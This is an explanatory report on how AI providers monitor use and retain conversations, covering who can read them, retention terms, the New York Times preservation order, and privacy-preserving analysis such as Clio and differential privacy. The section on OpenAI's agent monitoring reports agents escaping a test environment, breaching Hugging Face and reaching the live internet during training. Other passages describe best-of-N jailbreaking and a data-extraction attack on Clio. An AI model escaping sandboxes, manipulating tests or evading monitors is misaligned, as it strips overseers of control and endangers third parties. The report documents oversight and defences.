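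Problems reported by people went to the wrong team more often and took longer to resolve than those detected by monitors. A monitor's alert usually identifies the faulty service and often links to a repair guide.

The 38.3% covers only incidents that were noticed and entered in Microsoft's database, so it is not the share of all failures that monitors miss. The data also come from one company and end in early 2024, so today's monitors may do better. The study covers faults in the service, which users have every reason to report, but somebody who uses a chatbot to plan a crime will not report it. Human reports are therefore a much better safeguard against failures than against misuse, unless the victim or a bystander finds out.

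Users often object to a failure within the conversation, so developers can detect it without waiting for a formal complaint. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, describes how OpenAI uses reasoning models to read users' reactions and work out what the system did wrong. The method can find kinds of failure that nobody thought to write a classifier for. But it depends on the user noticing the failure, and the customer with the kettle was happy with her answer until the shop refused the refund.

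### What developers say they do

Sidhu and colleagues also surveyed the published safety frameworks of 11 developers, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. For each practice, they noted whether the company described it clearly, mentioned it only vaguely or left it out. The counts below come from their results, published in July 2026. A bug bounty is a payment to outsiders who report flaws, and red teaming means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave.

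| Practice | Clear | Vague | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring of outputs | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| Red teaming | 5 | 6 | 0 |
| Bug bounties | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| Monitoring of users | 7 | 0 | 4 |
| Channels for reporting problems | 6 | 0 | 5 |
| Escalation and whistleblowing | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Tracing outputs to downstream products | 2 | 0 | 9 |

All 11 mention monitoring outputs, but five give no operational detail. Only Microsoft and NVIDIA mention anything that would help trace harm to the products that other companies build on their models. NVIDIA, for example, states that its models add a watermark to their output that software can detect. A watermark alone would show that the model wrote an invented returns rule, but not necessarily which shop's chatbot sent it.

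The survey covers what companies publish, and they may do more or less than they say. For example, it lists no user monitoring for Anthropic, although Anthropic's account of computer use describes selecting individual users for review. A company can also publish a clear policy and apply it badly, which a survey of documents could not show.

### How OpenAI monitors its own agents

With an agent, the danger may come from the system rather than its user. OpenAI's staff work with the company's coding agent, Codex, which writes and runs code and so can do damage that nobody asked for. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that employees' use of a model trained for long tasks revealed failures that earlier tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and restored it after adding monitoring of whole tasks instead of single steps.

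OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment*, published on 29 October 2026, describes the system the company now runs internally. The system covers all internal Codex traffic and the training and testing of the company's most advanced models. Like the checks on ChatGPT users, it uses few resources at first and more on suspicious cases.

The layer that needs the least computing power uses activation probes, small classifiers that look for worrying patterns in the numbers a model computes as it works. OpenAI sets them to catch as much as possible and accepts the false alarms. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that the company also passes on a random 5% of the activity that the probes did not flag. OpenAI can use this sample to estimate what the probes miss. If it contained three bad cases, all the unflagged activity would probably contain about sixty.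 But a single rare case will usually fall outside the sample, as with the shop's sampled traces.

Codex traffic bypasses the probes and goes directly to an AI reviewer, which checks the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate tests. The review runs at the end of each turn and whenever the agent condenses its earlier work to free up memory. Because a turn can last a long time, OpenAI is moving towards a check at least every 30 minutes. The reviewer can detect misbehaviour only to the extent that it shows in the agent's reasoning and actions, and the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

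If the reviewer flags something, an investigating agent reads the full history and can run code in an isolated environment to check what happened. For sensitive work, a further automated check compares the transcript with network logs and other telemetry before alerting a person, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a news report in Spanish. This comparison is useful because network logs don't depend on the monitored agent's own account of what it did.

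The best evidence that the system works comes from a training run in September 2026, in which a model reached the live internet from an environment that OpenAI had meant to isolate. The monitors flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI then paused this kind of training for its frontier models while it strengthened the isolation. This one case does not show how many others the monitors missed, but the alert came while the run was still going and people could act on it.

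OpenAI also replayed a July incident in which its agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In the replay, the new monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents got out, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face in the real incident. This is weaker evidence than the September case, because OpenAI expanded the system after the July incident and ran the replay itself. Better monitors would not have helped in July, because OpenAI had not switched them on for the tests in which the incident began.

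## Who can read the records, and how long are they kept?

The provider's staff, an employer, a court or the police can read a stored conversation with an AI system. Each has access under different rules, and the person who wrote the messages often doesn't find out that someone has read them.

### The readers

A provider's staff mostly read conversations that software has flagged. OpenAI limits its reviewers' access to user information, has them work in secure systems and binds them to confidentiality. Users learn of a review if it ends in a ban, but OpenAI's description of the process doesn't mention notifying users when a reviewer dismisses a flag. Anthropic publishes more detail about who can read the conversations of business customers using its strongest models. According to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, no employee can read these stored conversations by default.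 A small group of approved reviewers can open flagged ones, and each access goes into a log they cannot edit. Eligible organisations can get their own audit logs, but these go to the organisation, not to the person who typed the messages.

Terms.Law, a website that analyses privacy terms, notes that Google disconnects chats from the user's account before sending them to reviewers at its outside service providers. This does not by itself remove a name that the user typed into the chat. Users can turn off the setting that saves their activity, but Google stated in May 2026 that it still uses chats held with the setting off, with some help from human reviewers, to protect itself, its users and the public.

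Outside suppliers get access through the deployer as well as the provider. The kitchen-appliance shop might pay an analytics firm to chart where its chatbot goes wrong. Anthropic's *API and data retention*, as it stood in November 2026, says business customers can have traces exported automatically in the OpenTelemetry format. After delivery, the recipient's own rules on storage and access apply, so an analytics firm could keep text for years that the provider never stored. Some suppliers handle messages on their way to the provider, as Cloudflare does when it decrypts requests that businesses send to OpenAI's US and European addresses. Large companies often have to tell their business customers about each new firm that holds those customers' data, but the woman with the kettle would probably have to look in the shop's privacy policy to find out who holds hers.

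An employer can often see more than any of these readers. Anthropic's Compliance API, which lets an organisation retrieve its own records, keeps a log of account activity for six years. It also keeps transcripts of sessions on employees' computers in tools such as Claude Code for six years, unless the employer sets a different period. OpenAI lets the administrator of a business workspace decide how long to keep conversations, with a minimum of 90 days according to its app listing on Slack. Whether employees are told about this depends mainly on the employer and on local employment law.

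Parents who link their ChatGPT account to their teenager's can change the teenager's settings but cannot read the conversations. If software detects possible signs of acute distress and human reviewers also see them, OpenAI may alert the parent by email, text message or push notification, sharing only the information needed to keep the teenager safe. In its description of these alerts, OpenAI doesn't say whether the teenager is told.

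Police and other agencies need valid legal process, such as a subpoena or a warrant, to obtain records. OpenAI's policy, in force since January 2026, makes an exception for emergencies in which the company believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury. An agency that has not yet obtained a warrant can ask a provider to preserve an account's data. Anthropic says the data is preserved for 90 days under US law and that such a request does not itself require the company to disclose anything. Parties to a civil lawsuit can also demand records. OpenAI (2026) promises to notify users before it discloses their data in a civil case, "where legally possible and appropriate".

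### Government requests to OpenAI

OpenAI sorts government requests into three kinds. Non-content requests are for details such as a user's name, email address and payments. Content requests, such as search warrants, cover the text and files in the user's inputs and outputs. Emergency requests are made under the exception for danger to life. The numbers in brackets show how many requests led OpenAI to disclose data.

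| Period | Non-content | Content | Emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 57 (43) | 13 (10) | 1 (1) |
| July–December 2025 | 224 (146) | 75 (62) | 10 (1) |
| January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |

The first two rows come from OpenAI's reports for late 2024 and late 2025. The last comes from OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*, which gives no disclosure figures for 2026. Non-content requests almost quadrupled in a year and then almost tripled in six months. In late 2025 OpenAI disclosed data in response to 65% of non-content requests (307 accounts) and 83% of content requests (84 accounts), but only one in ten emergency requests (1 account). These accounts are a tiny fraction of the service's hundreds of millions of users.

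These counts exclude national security requests, which US law allows companies to report only in broad ranges. For late 2025, OpenAI could say only that it had received between 0 and 249, affecting between 0 and 249 accounts. The counts also exclude cases that OpenAI refers to the police on its own initiative and the 126,597 reports it made in the first half of 2026 to the US clearing house for child sexual abuse material. They don't show how much text each disclosure contained, and a single account may hold years of conversations.

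An agency can also request records directly from the shop or the employer, in which case the provider receives no request to count. Anthropic asks agencies to do this where possible. It reported no government requests for January to June 2025, but an agency could still have obtained conversations with its model Claude this way.

### How long providers keep conversations

None of these readers can see a record once it has been deleted. The table gives the default retention periods for accounts with three large providers. An API is a programming interface that a business such as the shop uses to connect its own software to a model.

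| Account | Kept for | Used for training | Date of terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, personal | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | User decides in settings | June 2025 |
| ChatGPT Enterprise | Period set by the employer, then up to 30 days | Not by default | June 2025 |
| OpenAI API | Up to 30 days in abuse-monitoring logs | Only if the customer opts in | November 2026 |
| Claude, personal | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | Only if the user allows it | Undated |
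| Claude Enterprise | Period set by the employer | Only with permission | November 2026 |
| Claude API | Up to 30 days | Only with permission | November 2025 |
| Gemini, personal | 18 months, unless the user changes it | Unless the user turns off saved activity | 2026 |

Anthropic's retention terms for API customers are hard to determine. In November 2025, Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* committed the company to deleting data within 30 days. A year later, its developer documentation stated that the company does not retain conversation content by default, except for its strongest models.

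Deleting a chat also doesn't always remove all of its data. OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* says that files saved separately from a chat remain after the chat is deleted, and that the company may keep even a "temporary" chat for up to 30 days for safety purposes. Google's March 2025 notice allowed it to keep chats for up to three years if human reviewers had seen them, even if the user deleted them, and for up to 72 hours if saved activity was turned off. Terms.Law gives the same periods for 2026. Anthropic may keep chats in de-identified form for up to five years if the user allows training on them. If the user later deletes a chat, Anthropic leaves it out of future training but cannot remove it from models it has already trained.

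Providers can keep records much longer when they suspect misuse. OpenAI's terms for API customers allow longer storage, with no fixed limit, where it is reasonably necessary to protect the service or other people from harm. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* allows up to two years for flagged conversations and up to seven years for their safety scores. Most flags for very rare dangers are false, so many of the people whose records are kept longest may have done nothing wrong. A score can remain for five years after its conversation is deleted, so a later reader may see that someone was suspected but not the text that would clear them.

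### The New York Times case

One copyright lawsuit has exposed far more conversations than the government requests appear to have. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 over the use of its journalism, and other publishers brought similar cases. The publishers wanted to examine what ChatGPT had written for its users.

In May 2025 a federal court in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve conversations it would normally have deleted, including those users had deleted themselves. *NYT lawsuit forces OpenAI to keep 20M ChatGPT chats* (Gülen, 2025) dates the order to 13 May. The order covered free and paid personal accounts, small-team accounts and most API customers, according to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025). OpenAI objected that the plaintiffs were speculating that they might find something useful, and that keeping everything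 broke its promise to delete chats within 30 days.

OpenAI's duty to keep new conversations ended on 26 September 2025. In October, OpenAI said it still held a limited set from April to September because the Times continued to demand it. A small legal and security team had access to this set. OpenAI no longer had to keep conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom.

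The publishers also wanted to read conversations, but the two sides disagree on how many they asked for. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* puts the original demand at 1.4 billion, while The Decoder (2025) reports 120 million. OpenAI offered a sample of 20 million. It later proposed to search the sample itself and hand over only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' work, but Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered it to produce all 20 million with identifying details removed. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025), the sample was drawn at random from December 2022 to November 2024 and excluded business and API customers. It therefore included no chats that had been kept only because of the preservation order.

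OpenAI argued that 99.99% of the sample had nothing to do with the case, which would leave about 2,000 relevant conversations. Analytics Insight's *Judge Orders OpenAI to Hand Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* reports that the court said the logs could help assess the alleged copying, the damages and OpenAI's defence of fair use, the US rule that permits some copying without a licence. There is a good reason to want the other conversations too, because measuring how often ChatGPT reproduces news articles requires knowing how often it doesn't, and a search run by the defendant finds only conversations that match its search terms. But this is a stronger reason to disclose a count of the conversations than their full text.

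The two sides also disagreed about whether removing identifying details protects people. In its objection of 10 December 2025, OpenAI (2025) cited an article by the legal scholar Paul Ohm on the failure of anonymisation. Wang considered removing identifying details sufficient when combined with a protective order, which restricts who may see the material and what they may do with it. OpenAI also complained that Wang and the Times relied on Anthropic's willingness to produce five million conversations in its own litigation.

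On 2 December 2025 Wang refused to reconsider and gave OpenAI seven days to comply. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her rulings on 5 January 2026, finding them "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law", as quoted in ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. OpenAI has since complied, using controls meant to stop the Times from copying or printing irrelevant material. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million output logs, dating from before it installed a filter against reproducing protected books and articles. The parties were still arguing over evidence in October 2026.

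### Early deletion and the need for evidence

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to collect no more personal data than they need for a stated purpose, and to delete it once they no longer need it. Court orders and other laws can require companies to keep data longer. The EU's own AI Act, for example, sets minimum retention periods for certain logs. The GDPR resolves part of this conflict by limiting a person's right to have data erased. That right does not apply if the law of the EU or a member state requires the company to keep the data, or if somebody needs it for a legal claim. OpenAI had some basis for arguing that the preservation order conflicted with the GDPR, because an American court's order is not EU or member state law, but the exception for legal claims made the argument inconclusive.

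OpenAI's *California privacy rights reporting* (2026) counts 751,976 deletion requests from users worldwide in 2024. The company fulfilled 739,248 of them at least in part.

Early deletion can also hurt the person it is meant to protect. The shop's chatbot promised a sixty-day return period, so a customer might rely on that promise on day 59, almost a month after the provider deleted its log of the conversation on day 30. The shop could keep its own copy until the promise expired, but it would then also keep the conversations of thousands of customers who never complained, and a court or a thief could obtain them.

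### Zero data retention and its exceptions

Under zero data retention, a provider agrees not to store a customer's inputs and outputs after processing them. The preservation order in the Times case did not affect OpenAI customers with such an agreement, because OpenAI had nothing of theirs to preserve. OpenAI and Anthropic offer this arrangement only to business customers they approve. Anthropic does not offer it for personal plans, or for its Team and Enterprise products except through a separate offer for Claude Code.

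Even a customer approved for zero data retention may have some data stored, because some features cannot work without storage. Anthropic, for example, keeps batches of queued requests for 29 days and does not block these customers from using the feature. A programmer at the shop could therefore put its customers' messages into storage just by choosing this cheaper way to process them. OpenAI's interfaces for saved conversations and files also store content regardless of the agreement.

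Other exceptions concern safety. OpenAI keeps images that its software flags as possible child sexual abuse and has people review them. It must report such images by law. If it needs to investigate or prevent a severe risk, it can give a customer written notice that a model will no longer be covered by zero data retention, and then store and read whatever its classifiers flag. Anthropic may keep flagged inputs and outputs for up to two years, whatever retention arrangement the customer has.

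When a customer uses a model through a cloud firm, that firm adds its own rules. On Amazon's Bedrock service, customers choose a retention mode. AWS's *Data retention* describes one called "none", in which Amazon neither stores requests durably nor shares them with the model's developer. If a model requires retention and the customer's mode doesn't allow it, Bedrock refuses the request.

### Whether the strongest models are available without retention

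Since 9 June 2026, when it released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic has excluded its strongest models from zero data retention by default. *Covered Models* extends the exclusion to their successors, most recently Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November, and requires at least 30 days' storage. The company argues that it needs stored requests to detect misuse that is visible only as a pattern, such as best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping that one gets past the safeguards.

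Many businesses refused these terms. Willing (2026) reports in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that Microsoft restricted its employees' use of the models, and that banks, healthcare providers and law firms could not adopt them. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* adds that the ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models, declined to run its verified tests of Fable 5 because they would have exposed its private questions.

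In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models*, published on 19 August 2026, OpenAI promised to keep offering zero data retention for its most capable models and previewed a system called Private Safety Processing. The system uses software to look for patterns across related requests. Those requests either stay on the customer's own infrastructure or are stored on OpenAI's, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. If the software finds something, OpenAI receives the category and severity of the alert but not the text.

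Anthropic announced a similar design within two weeks. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes storing the monitoring data in the customer's cloud account and sending flags directly to the customer's staff. Eligible customers may use the Fable models with zero data retention until the new system is ready. Willing's headline overstates the terms, though, because in November 2026 Anthropic still listed 30-day retention as the default for every covered model.

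In both designs, the company's software has to read the text, even if its employees can't. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, written in August, notes that neither company had published an independent audit of its design or addressed whether a court could obtain logs from a customer's servers in a lawsuit against the AI company.

The episode is relevant to a wider worry that providers will compete by monitoring less. In its August 2026 risk report, quoted in the same comparison, Anthropic predicted that retention would be unpopular and could lose the company business if rivals did not require it too. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic's Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* (2026) called OpenAI's announcement a "competitive wedge", and Anthropic relaxed its terms soon afterwards. This fits the worry, but customers had been objecting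 since June, and many had legal duties of confidentiality that did not arise from competition between providers.

Anthropic gave up some monitoring, at least for a time. Customers with the temporary exemption still face checks on each request and Anthropic's other enforcement, but Anthropic had argued that checking requests one at a time was not enough. The permanent design restores the search for patterns across requests and leaves the customer to investigate what it finds. That works well if a thief has stolen an employee's password, but less well if the customer's own managers are behind the misuse, because the alert goes to their company.

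## Can companies study how AI is used without reading people's conversations?

Many questions about how people use an AI system are about groups rather than individuals. OpenAI can count how many people ask ChatGPT for help with writing without any employee seeing what they wrote. Several AI companies have built systems in which an AI model reads the conversations and staff receive only totals or descriptions of large groups. These systems protect users from curious employees and from readers of the published results, but the company still has to collect and process the text, so they don't protect users from a court order or a theft of the stored conversations.

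### How Clio works

Anthropic presented its system, Clio, in December 2024. It works in a series of steps (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024). Suppose a user asks Claude to help her write to her mother's employer. Her mother, Ruth, is a bus driver in Leeds and has Parkinson's disease.

1. A model answers set questions about each conversation, such as what task the user wants done, with instructions to leave out private details. Here it might write that the user wants help with a letter to an employer about a relative's illness.
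2. Another program turns each answer into a list of numbers, so that answers with similar meanings get similar numbers. An algorithm called k-means then sorts the answers into groups. It assigns each answer to the nearest of k centres, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats.
3. Clio drops every group with too few conversations or too few different accounts.
4. A larger model reads a sample of the answers in each remaining group and writes a title and a short description, again with instructions to omit private details.
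5. A further model rates the privacy of each description from 1 (identifies a person or small group) to 5 (identifies nobody), and Clio removes the descriptions that contain private information.

Anthropic's analysts might then see a group called "write workplace letters about health" and its size, but nothing about Ruth. Tamkin and colleagues estimate that processing 100,000 conversations costs about $49.

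To test whether the groups reflect what people talk about, the researchers had a model write 19,476 artificial conversations in 15 languages on 20 known topics. Clio matched 94% of them to the right topic, compared with 5% for guessing. On a similar set about harmful topics, such as making illegal drugs, it matched 84%. The researchers attributed some of the difference to the model that wrote these conversations, which tended to be evasive. Employees still had to read some real conversations to check Clio's summaries. They read 200, half of which Anthropic's safety software had flagged, and judged 96% of the summaries accurate.

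For the privacy test, an AI model rated 5,000 conversations on the same five-point scale. About 10% of the raw conversations scored 1 or 2, which Anthropic counts as private. After the first step, that share fell to about 1.5%, and none of the final group descriptions scored 3 or below.

This result depends on the accuracy of the model that did the rating. The model classified 98% of 1,237 test examples correctly, but the researchers had made the private examples by inserting fictional personal details into harmless descriptions. The test is therefore weak evidence that the model would detect ordinary details that identify somebody only in combination.

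Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data* tells users that employees have no access to raw conversations and that the company never analyses a specific person's behaviour. Those assurances apply to research on general usage. For safety work, Anthropic switches off the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace the results to accounts. In one case, Clio grouped many accounts that were asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules on its own, but staff investigated the accounts, found that they were coordinated, and banned them.

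### Outside researchers and the wording of questions

Anthropic has since renamed the system Anthropic Insights and opened it to a few outside researchers. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot with groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Each group wrote its own questions, and Claude answered them for about 250,000 conversations. The Stanford group found that in over half of conversations, people gave Claude work that affects others or is hard to undo.

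The researchers received only group descriptions and totals. Anthropic's staff read every description before passing it on, and redacted or removed between 1.8% and 3.3% of the groups in each study.

Badly worded questions were hard to spot because nobody could read the conversations. The researchers first tried their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, where they could compare the answers with the text. But WildChat contains more casual and creative use than Claude's traffic, so some questions that worked there gave misleading results in the real study. Anthropic withheld all the answers to one of Oxford's questions for this reason.

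Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) advises against using the groups to measure how common a harm is. Two runs on the same conversations produce different groups. If a question asks what Claude did wrong and has no option for "nothing", Claude will find a fault in every conversation. The descriptions also tend to be exaggerated, partly because the instructions favour clear descriptions of harmful behaviour, so ordinary legal guidance may become "uncredentialed legal advice". Anthropic recommends using fixed categories for counting.

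### OpenAI's fixed categories

OpenAI's main study of ChatGPT, *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), took that approach, using automated classifiers to label a representative sample of conversations. According to the HBS AI Institute, the sample held about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025. Software removed identifying details before the classifiers labelled the messages, and nobody on the research team saw what users had written. David Deming, one of the researchers, writes in his newsletter forklightning that the team used GPT-5 to label, among other things, whether a message concerned work, its topic and how satisfied the user seemed.

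*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026), which looked for weaknesses in several of these systems, reports that OpenAI's study used five classifiers with up to 333 labels each, and that OpenAI published only figures that combined data from at least 100 users.

OpenAI's approach is better suited to measuring trends, because a company can compare the count for a fixed category from one month to the next. But classifiers can only apply labels that someone has already defined. They would probably have labeled the keyword requests as marketing, along with thousands of legitimate ones, whereas Clio could group them separately without anyone having predicted the scheme.

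The study also covers only consumer accounts and excludes people under 18 and anyone not logged in, according to United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*. Its figures therefore don't show how customers use a shop's chatbot built on OpenAI's models. Anthropic's published results leave out business customers too.

### Learning about people from cleaned text

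Both companies rely partly on removing identifying details, but a text without names can still identify a person. In *A False Sense of Privacy*, Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025) measured how much someone who already knew a little about a person could learn from cleaned records. They split each original record into single facts and gave a simulated attacker three of them, reworded. Search software then found the cleaned record that best matched those facts, and a language model judged how much of the original information that record still contained.

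Xin and colleagues tested patient descriptions after Microsoft's commercial Azure tool had removed identifying details. An attacker could still infer 74% of the original information. The researchers also trained a model on private records and had it write artificial ones to release instead, but 48% of the information still leaked.

The patient descriptions came from questions for American medical licensing exams, so the test did not expose real patients. The 74% figure also includes symptoms, which a tool for removing names and addresses isn't built to delete. It measures how much an attacker learns, not the share of people an attacker could identify.

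Clio should be harder to attack because it releases descriptions of groups instead of cleaned records. Annamalai and colleagues tested this on their own copy of Clio, not on Anthropic's live system. They mixed artificial medical conversations with 1,000 real ones from WildChat. They assumed an attacker knew a target's age, gender and one symptom, and wanted to learn the target's disease. The attacker could plant conversations in the data, written so that Clio would group them with the target's conversation and reveal the disease in the group's description.

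When the copy ran on Claude models, the attacker named the right disease for 39 of 100 targets. An AI model that guessed from the age, gender and symptom alone got 22 right. With Qwen, a family of openly available models, the attack succeeded for 81. In a more cautious version, the attacker named a disease only if it appeared in a description that matched the target. With Claude, the attacker then gave an answer for only 17% of targets, but every answer was correct.

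Clio's final privacy check did not stop the attack. Across four families of models, the attacker extracted diseases from 163 group descriptions, and the checking model flagged none as a violation. It gave more than half the top score for privacy, often on the grounds that they contained no names or locations. Anthropic's own test of its rating model could have missed this weakness.

The attack became much less effective as the number of conversations grew. With five known symptoms and Claude models, the cautious attacker got an answer for 26% of targets among 1,000 conversations, 8% among 10,000 and 2% among 100,000. The answers it got among 100,000 conversations were still all correct.

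Anthropic considers it impractical to attack its live system with planted conversations. It announces a study's dates only afterwards, draws a random sample from a very large volume of traffic, and has people check the results. The target's conversation must also be in the sample, which is unlikely when a study uses a small share of the traffic. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people they know, could learn a study's design in advance, and that malicious users reportedly already send Claude very large numbers of conversations.

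Auditors at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the pilot's group descriptions and failed, although they linked one group to a popular open-source project. The audit does not settle the disagreement, because Anthropic had already produced the descriptions and the auditors could not try planting conversations. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum group size substantially in future studies. The danger to any one user of the live system appears small now, but it depends on sampling and review procedures that Anthropic can change.

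### How differential privacy works

*Differential privacy* offers a guarantee that does not depend on what a model recognises as private. It limits how much one person's data can affect a published result, usually by adding random noise. A method M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if

Pr[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) in S] + δ

D is a dataset, and D′ is the same dataset with one person's data added or removed. M(D) is the result the method publishes from D, which varies from run to run because of the noise. S is any set of possible results, such as all counts above 1,000, and Pr means probability. The number ε (epsilon) limits the effect of one person's data, which can raise or lower the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε, so a smaller ε means more privacy. The number δ (delta) is a small extra allowance, such as 0.00001, for unlikely results that break this limit. The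 inequality has to hold for every such pair of datasets and every S.

Suppose a company publishes how many users asked about a certain illness last month, counting each user at most once. Adding or removing one person changes the count by at most 1, so for ε = 0.5 and δ = 0, the company adds noise from a Laplace distribution with scale 1/0.5 = 2. The noise is equally likely to be positive or negative, and small values are more likely than large ones. The probability that it changes the count by more than t is e^(−t/2), which is about 5% for t = 6.

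If 1,000 users asked about the illness, the published number will therefore usually be between 994 and 1,006, an error of at most 0.6%. If three users asked, it will usually be between −3 and 9, and about 11% of the time it will be zero or less. If nobody asked, it will be three or more about 11% of the time, so a reader can't reliably tell whether three users asked or none did.

The noise protects the members of the large group too. An attacker might know which other users asked and think there is a 50% chance that Maria Lopez did. Since e^0.5 is about 1.65, no published number can raise that probability above 1.65/2.65, or about 62%. Without noise, the attacker could subtract the known users from the total and find out whether she asked.

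The protection weakens each time the company publishes another figure about the same people. Ten weekly counts with an ε of 0.5 each add up to an ε of 5, which raises the factor from 1.65 to about 148. The protection also depends on counting each user only once. If one person could add twenty to the count, the company would need noise of scale 40 to give the same protection.

### What the noise costs on chatbot logs

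*Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at Google that works much like Clio but satisfies differential privacy. The system adds noise when it calculates the centres of the groups of conversations and again when it counts their members, and it drops any group whose noisy size falls below a threshold. A model then picks up to five keywords from a prepared list for each sampled conversation, and the system adds noise to the keyword counts. The model that writes the descriptions receives only the most frequent keywords, not the conversations themselves.

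The researchers ran Urania on a public collection of chatbot conversations and compared its output with that of a simplified Clio. The table shows what share of the simplified Clio's topics also appeared in Urania's descriptions. Each total ε includes 1 for the group sizes and 1 for the keyword list.

| ε for grouping | ε for keywords | Total ε | Topics covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | No noise | No limit | 90.7% |
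| 10 | 5 | 17 | 72.3% |
| 8 | 4 | 14 | 46.1% |
| 4 | 2 | 8 | 27.1% |
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 7.8% |

At its strictest setting, Urania lost more than 90% of the topics and produced about 300 groups, compared with about 3,700 at its loosest. Yet a total ε of 5 still allows one conversation to change the probability of a result by a factor of 148. Liu and colleagues attribute much of the loss to their method for private grouping, so a better algorithm might recover some of it.

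An AI judge preferred Urania's descriptions to the simplified Clio's in 62% to 70% of comparisons. But both sets of descriptions were poor, averaging below 1.4 when a model scored them separately on a scale of 1 to 5. Noise also damaged the artificial records that Xin and colleagues tested. Differential privacy lowered the quality of the text by 36% and made the patient descriptions less useful for answering exam questions than no description at all.

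Even a weak guarantee can help in practice. Annamalai and colleagues repeated their cautious attack on versions of Urania with an ε of 25 and 50. With Claude models, 48% of the diseases the attack extracted were correct at an ε of 25 and 65% at an ε of 50, compared with 100% against Clio. Accuracy fell because the noise sometimes put an unrelated disease into the description.

Urania's guarantee covers one conversation, so a person who has had two hundred gets much less protection. In *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation*, Razeghi (2026) proposes a way to cover everything a user wrote. The system adds up each user's contributions to a list of topics and, if the total exceeds a set limit, scales it down to that limit. With a limit of 1, someone who wrote twenty messages about an illness would count no more than someone who wrote one. But the topics must be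 fixed without looking at the private data, so the system cannot discover new ones as Clio can. Razeghi tested this protection on Amazon and Yelp reviews, not on chatbot logs.

Differential privacy also protects only what leaves the system. As Liu and colleagues acknowledge, it does not remove the risk of collecting everyone's conversations in one place or of processing them with another company's models. Secure hardware addresses these risks. Some processors can run a program in a sealed area of memory that the machine's owner cannot read, and can issue a signed statement identifying that program. A company could analyse its logs there and release only totals with noise added.

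Users would then no longer have to trust the company's staff with their text, but they would have to trust the chip's manufacturer and whoever checked the program. The hardware doesn't stop a published result from identifying somebody, so a company would also need the noise.

### Why hiding individuals hides rare dangers

A method that hides individuals also hides a few dangerous users. In the formula, let S be the results that would set off an alarm, and suppose the alarm goes off in 1% of months when nobody is planning an attack. With an ε of 0.5 and a δ of 0, one person planning an attack can raise that probability to at most 1.65%. With three people, the factor applies three times, so the limit is about 4.5%. The company would miss them more than 95% of the time, whatever analysis it ran on the noisy figures.

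Minimum group sizes have a similar effect without adding noise. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding rare behaviour, such as a single case of extreme misuse. A company can't avoid this problem by protecting only harmless people, because it would first have to find out who they are. Anthropic instead lifts the minimum sizes for safety work, which gives up the privacy protection they provide.

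### Trends and single incidents

Aggregate methods work well for questions about large numbers of people. If weekly complaints about refused refunds rose from 1,000 to 1,300 across all the shops that use a model, the provider would easily see the change despite noise of scale 2. It could also compare languages or look for unexpected uses after launching a new feature. Fixed categories are safer for tracking changes over time, because Clio's groups can differ between runs even when the traffic hasn't changed.

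A provider can also use these methods to check its other monitoring. Tamkin and colleagues had a model rate how worrying a sample of conversations was, then compared the ratings, group by group, with the flags from Anthropic's safety classifiers. The classifiers wrongly flagged many requests for help with job applications and many conversations about monsters' combat statistics in Dungeons & Dragons. They also often missed translations of sexually explicit text, which Anthropic's rules prohibit. The company could correct both kinds of error without knowing who wrote the messages.

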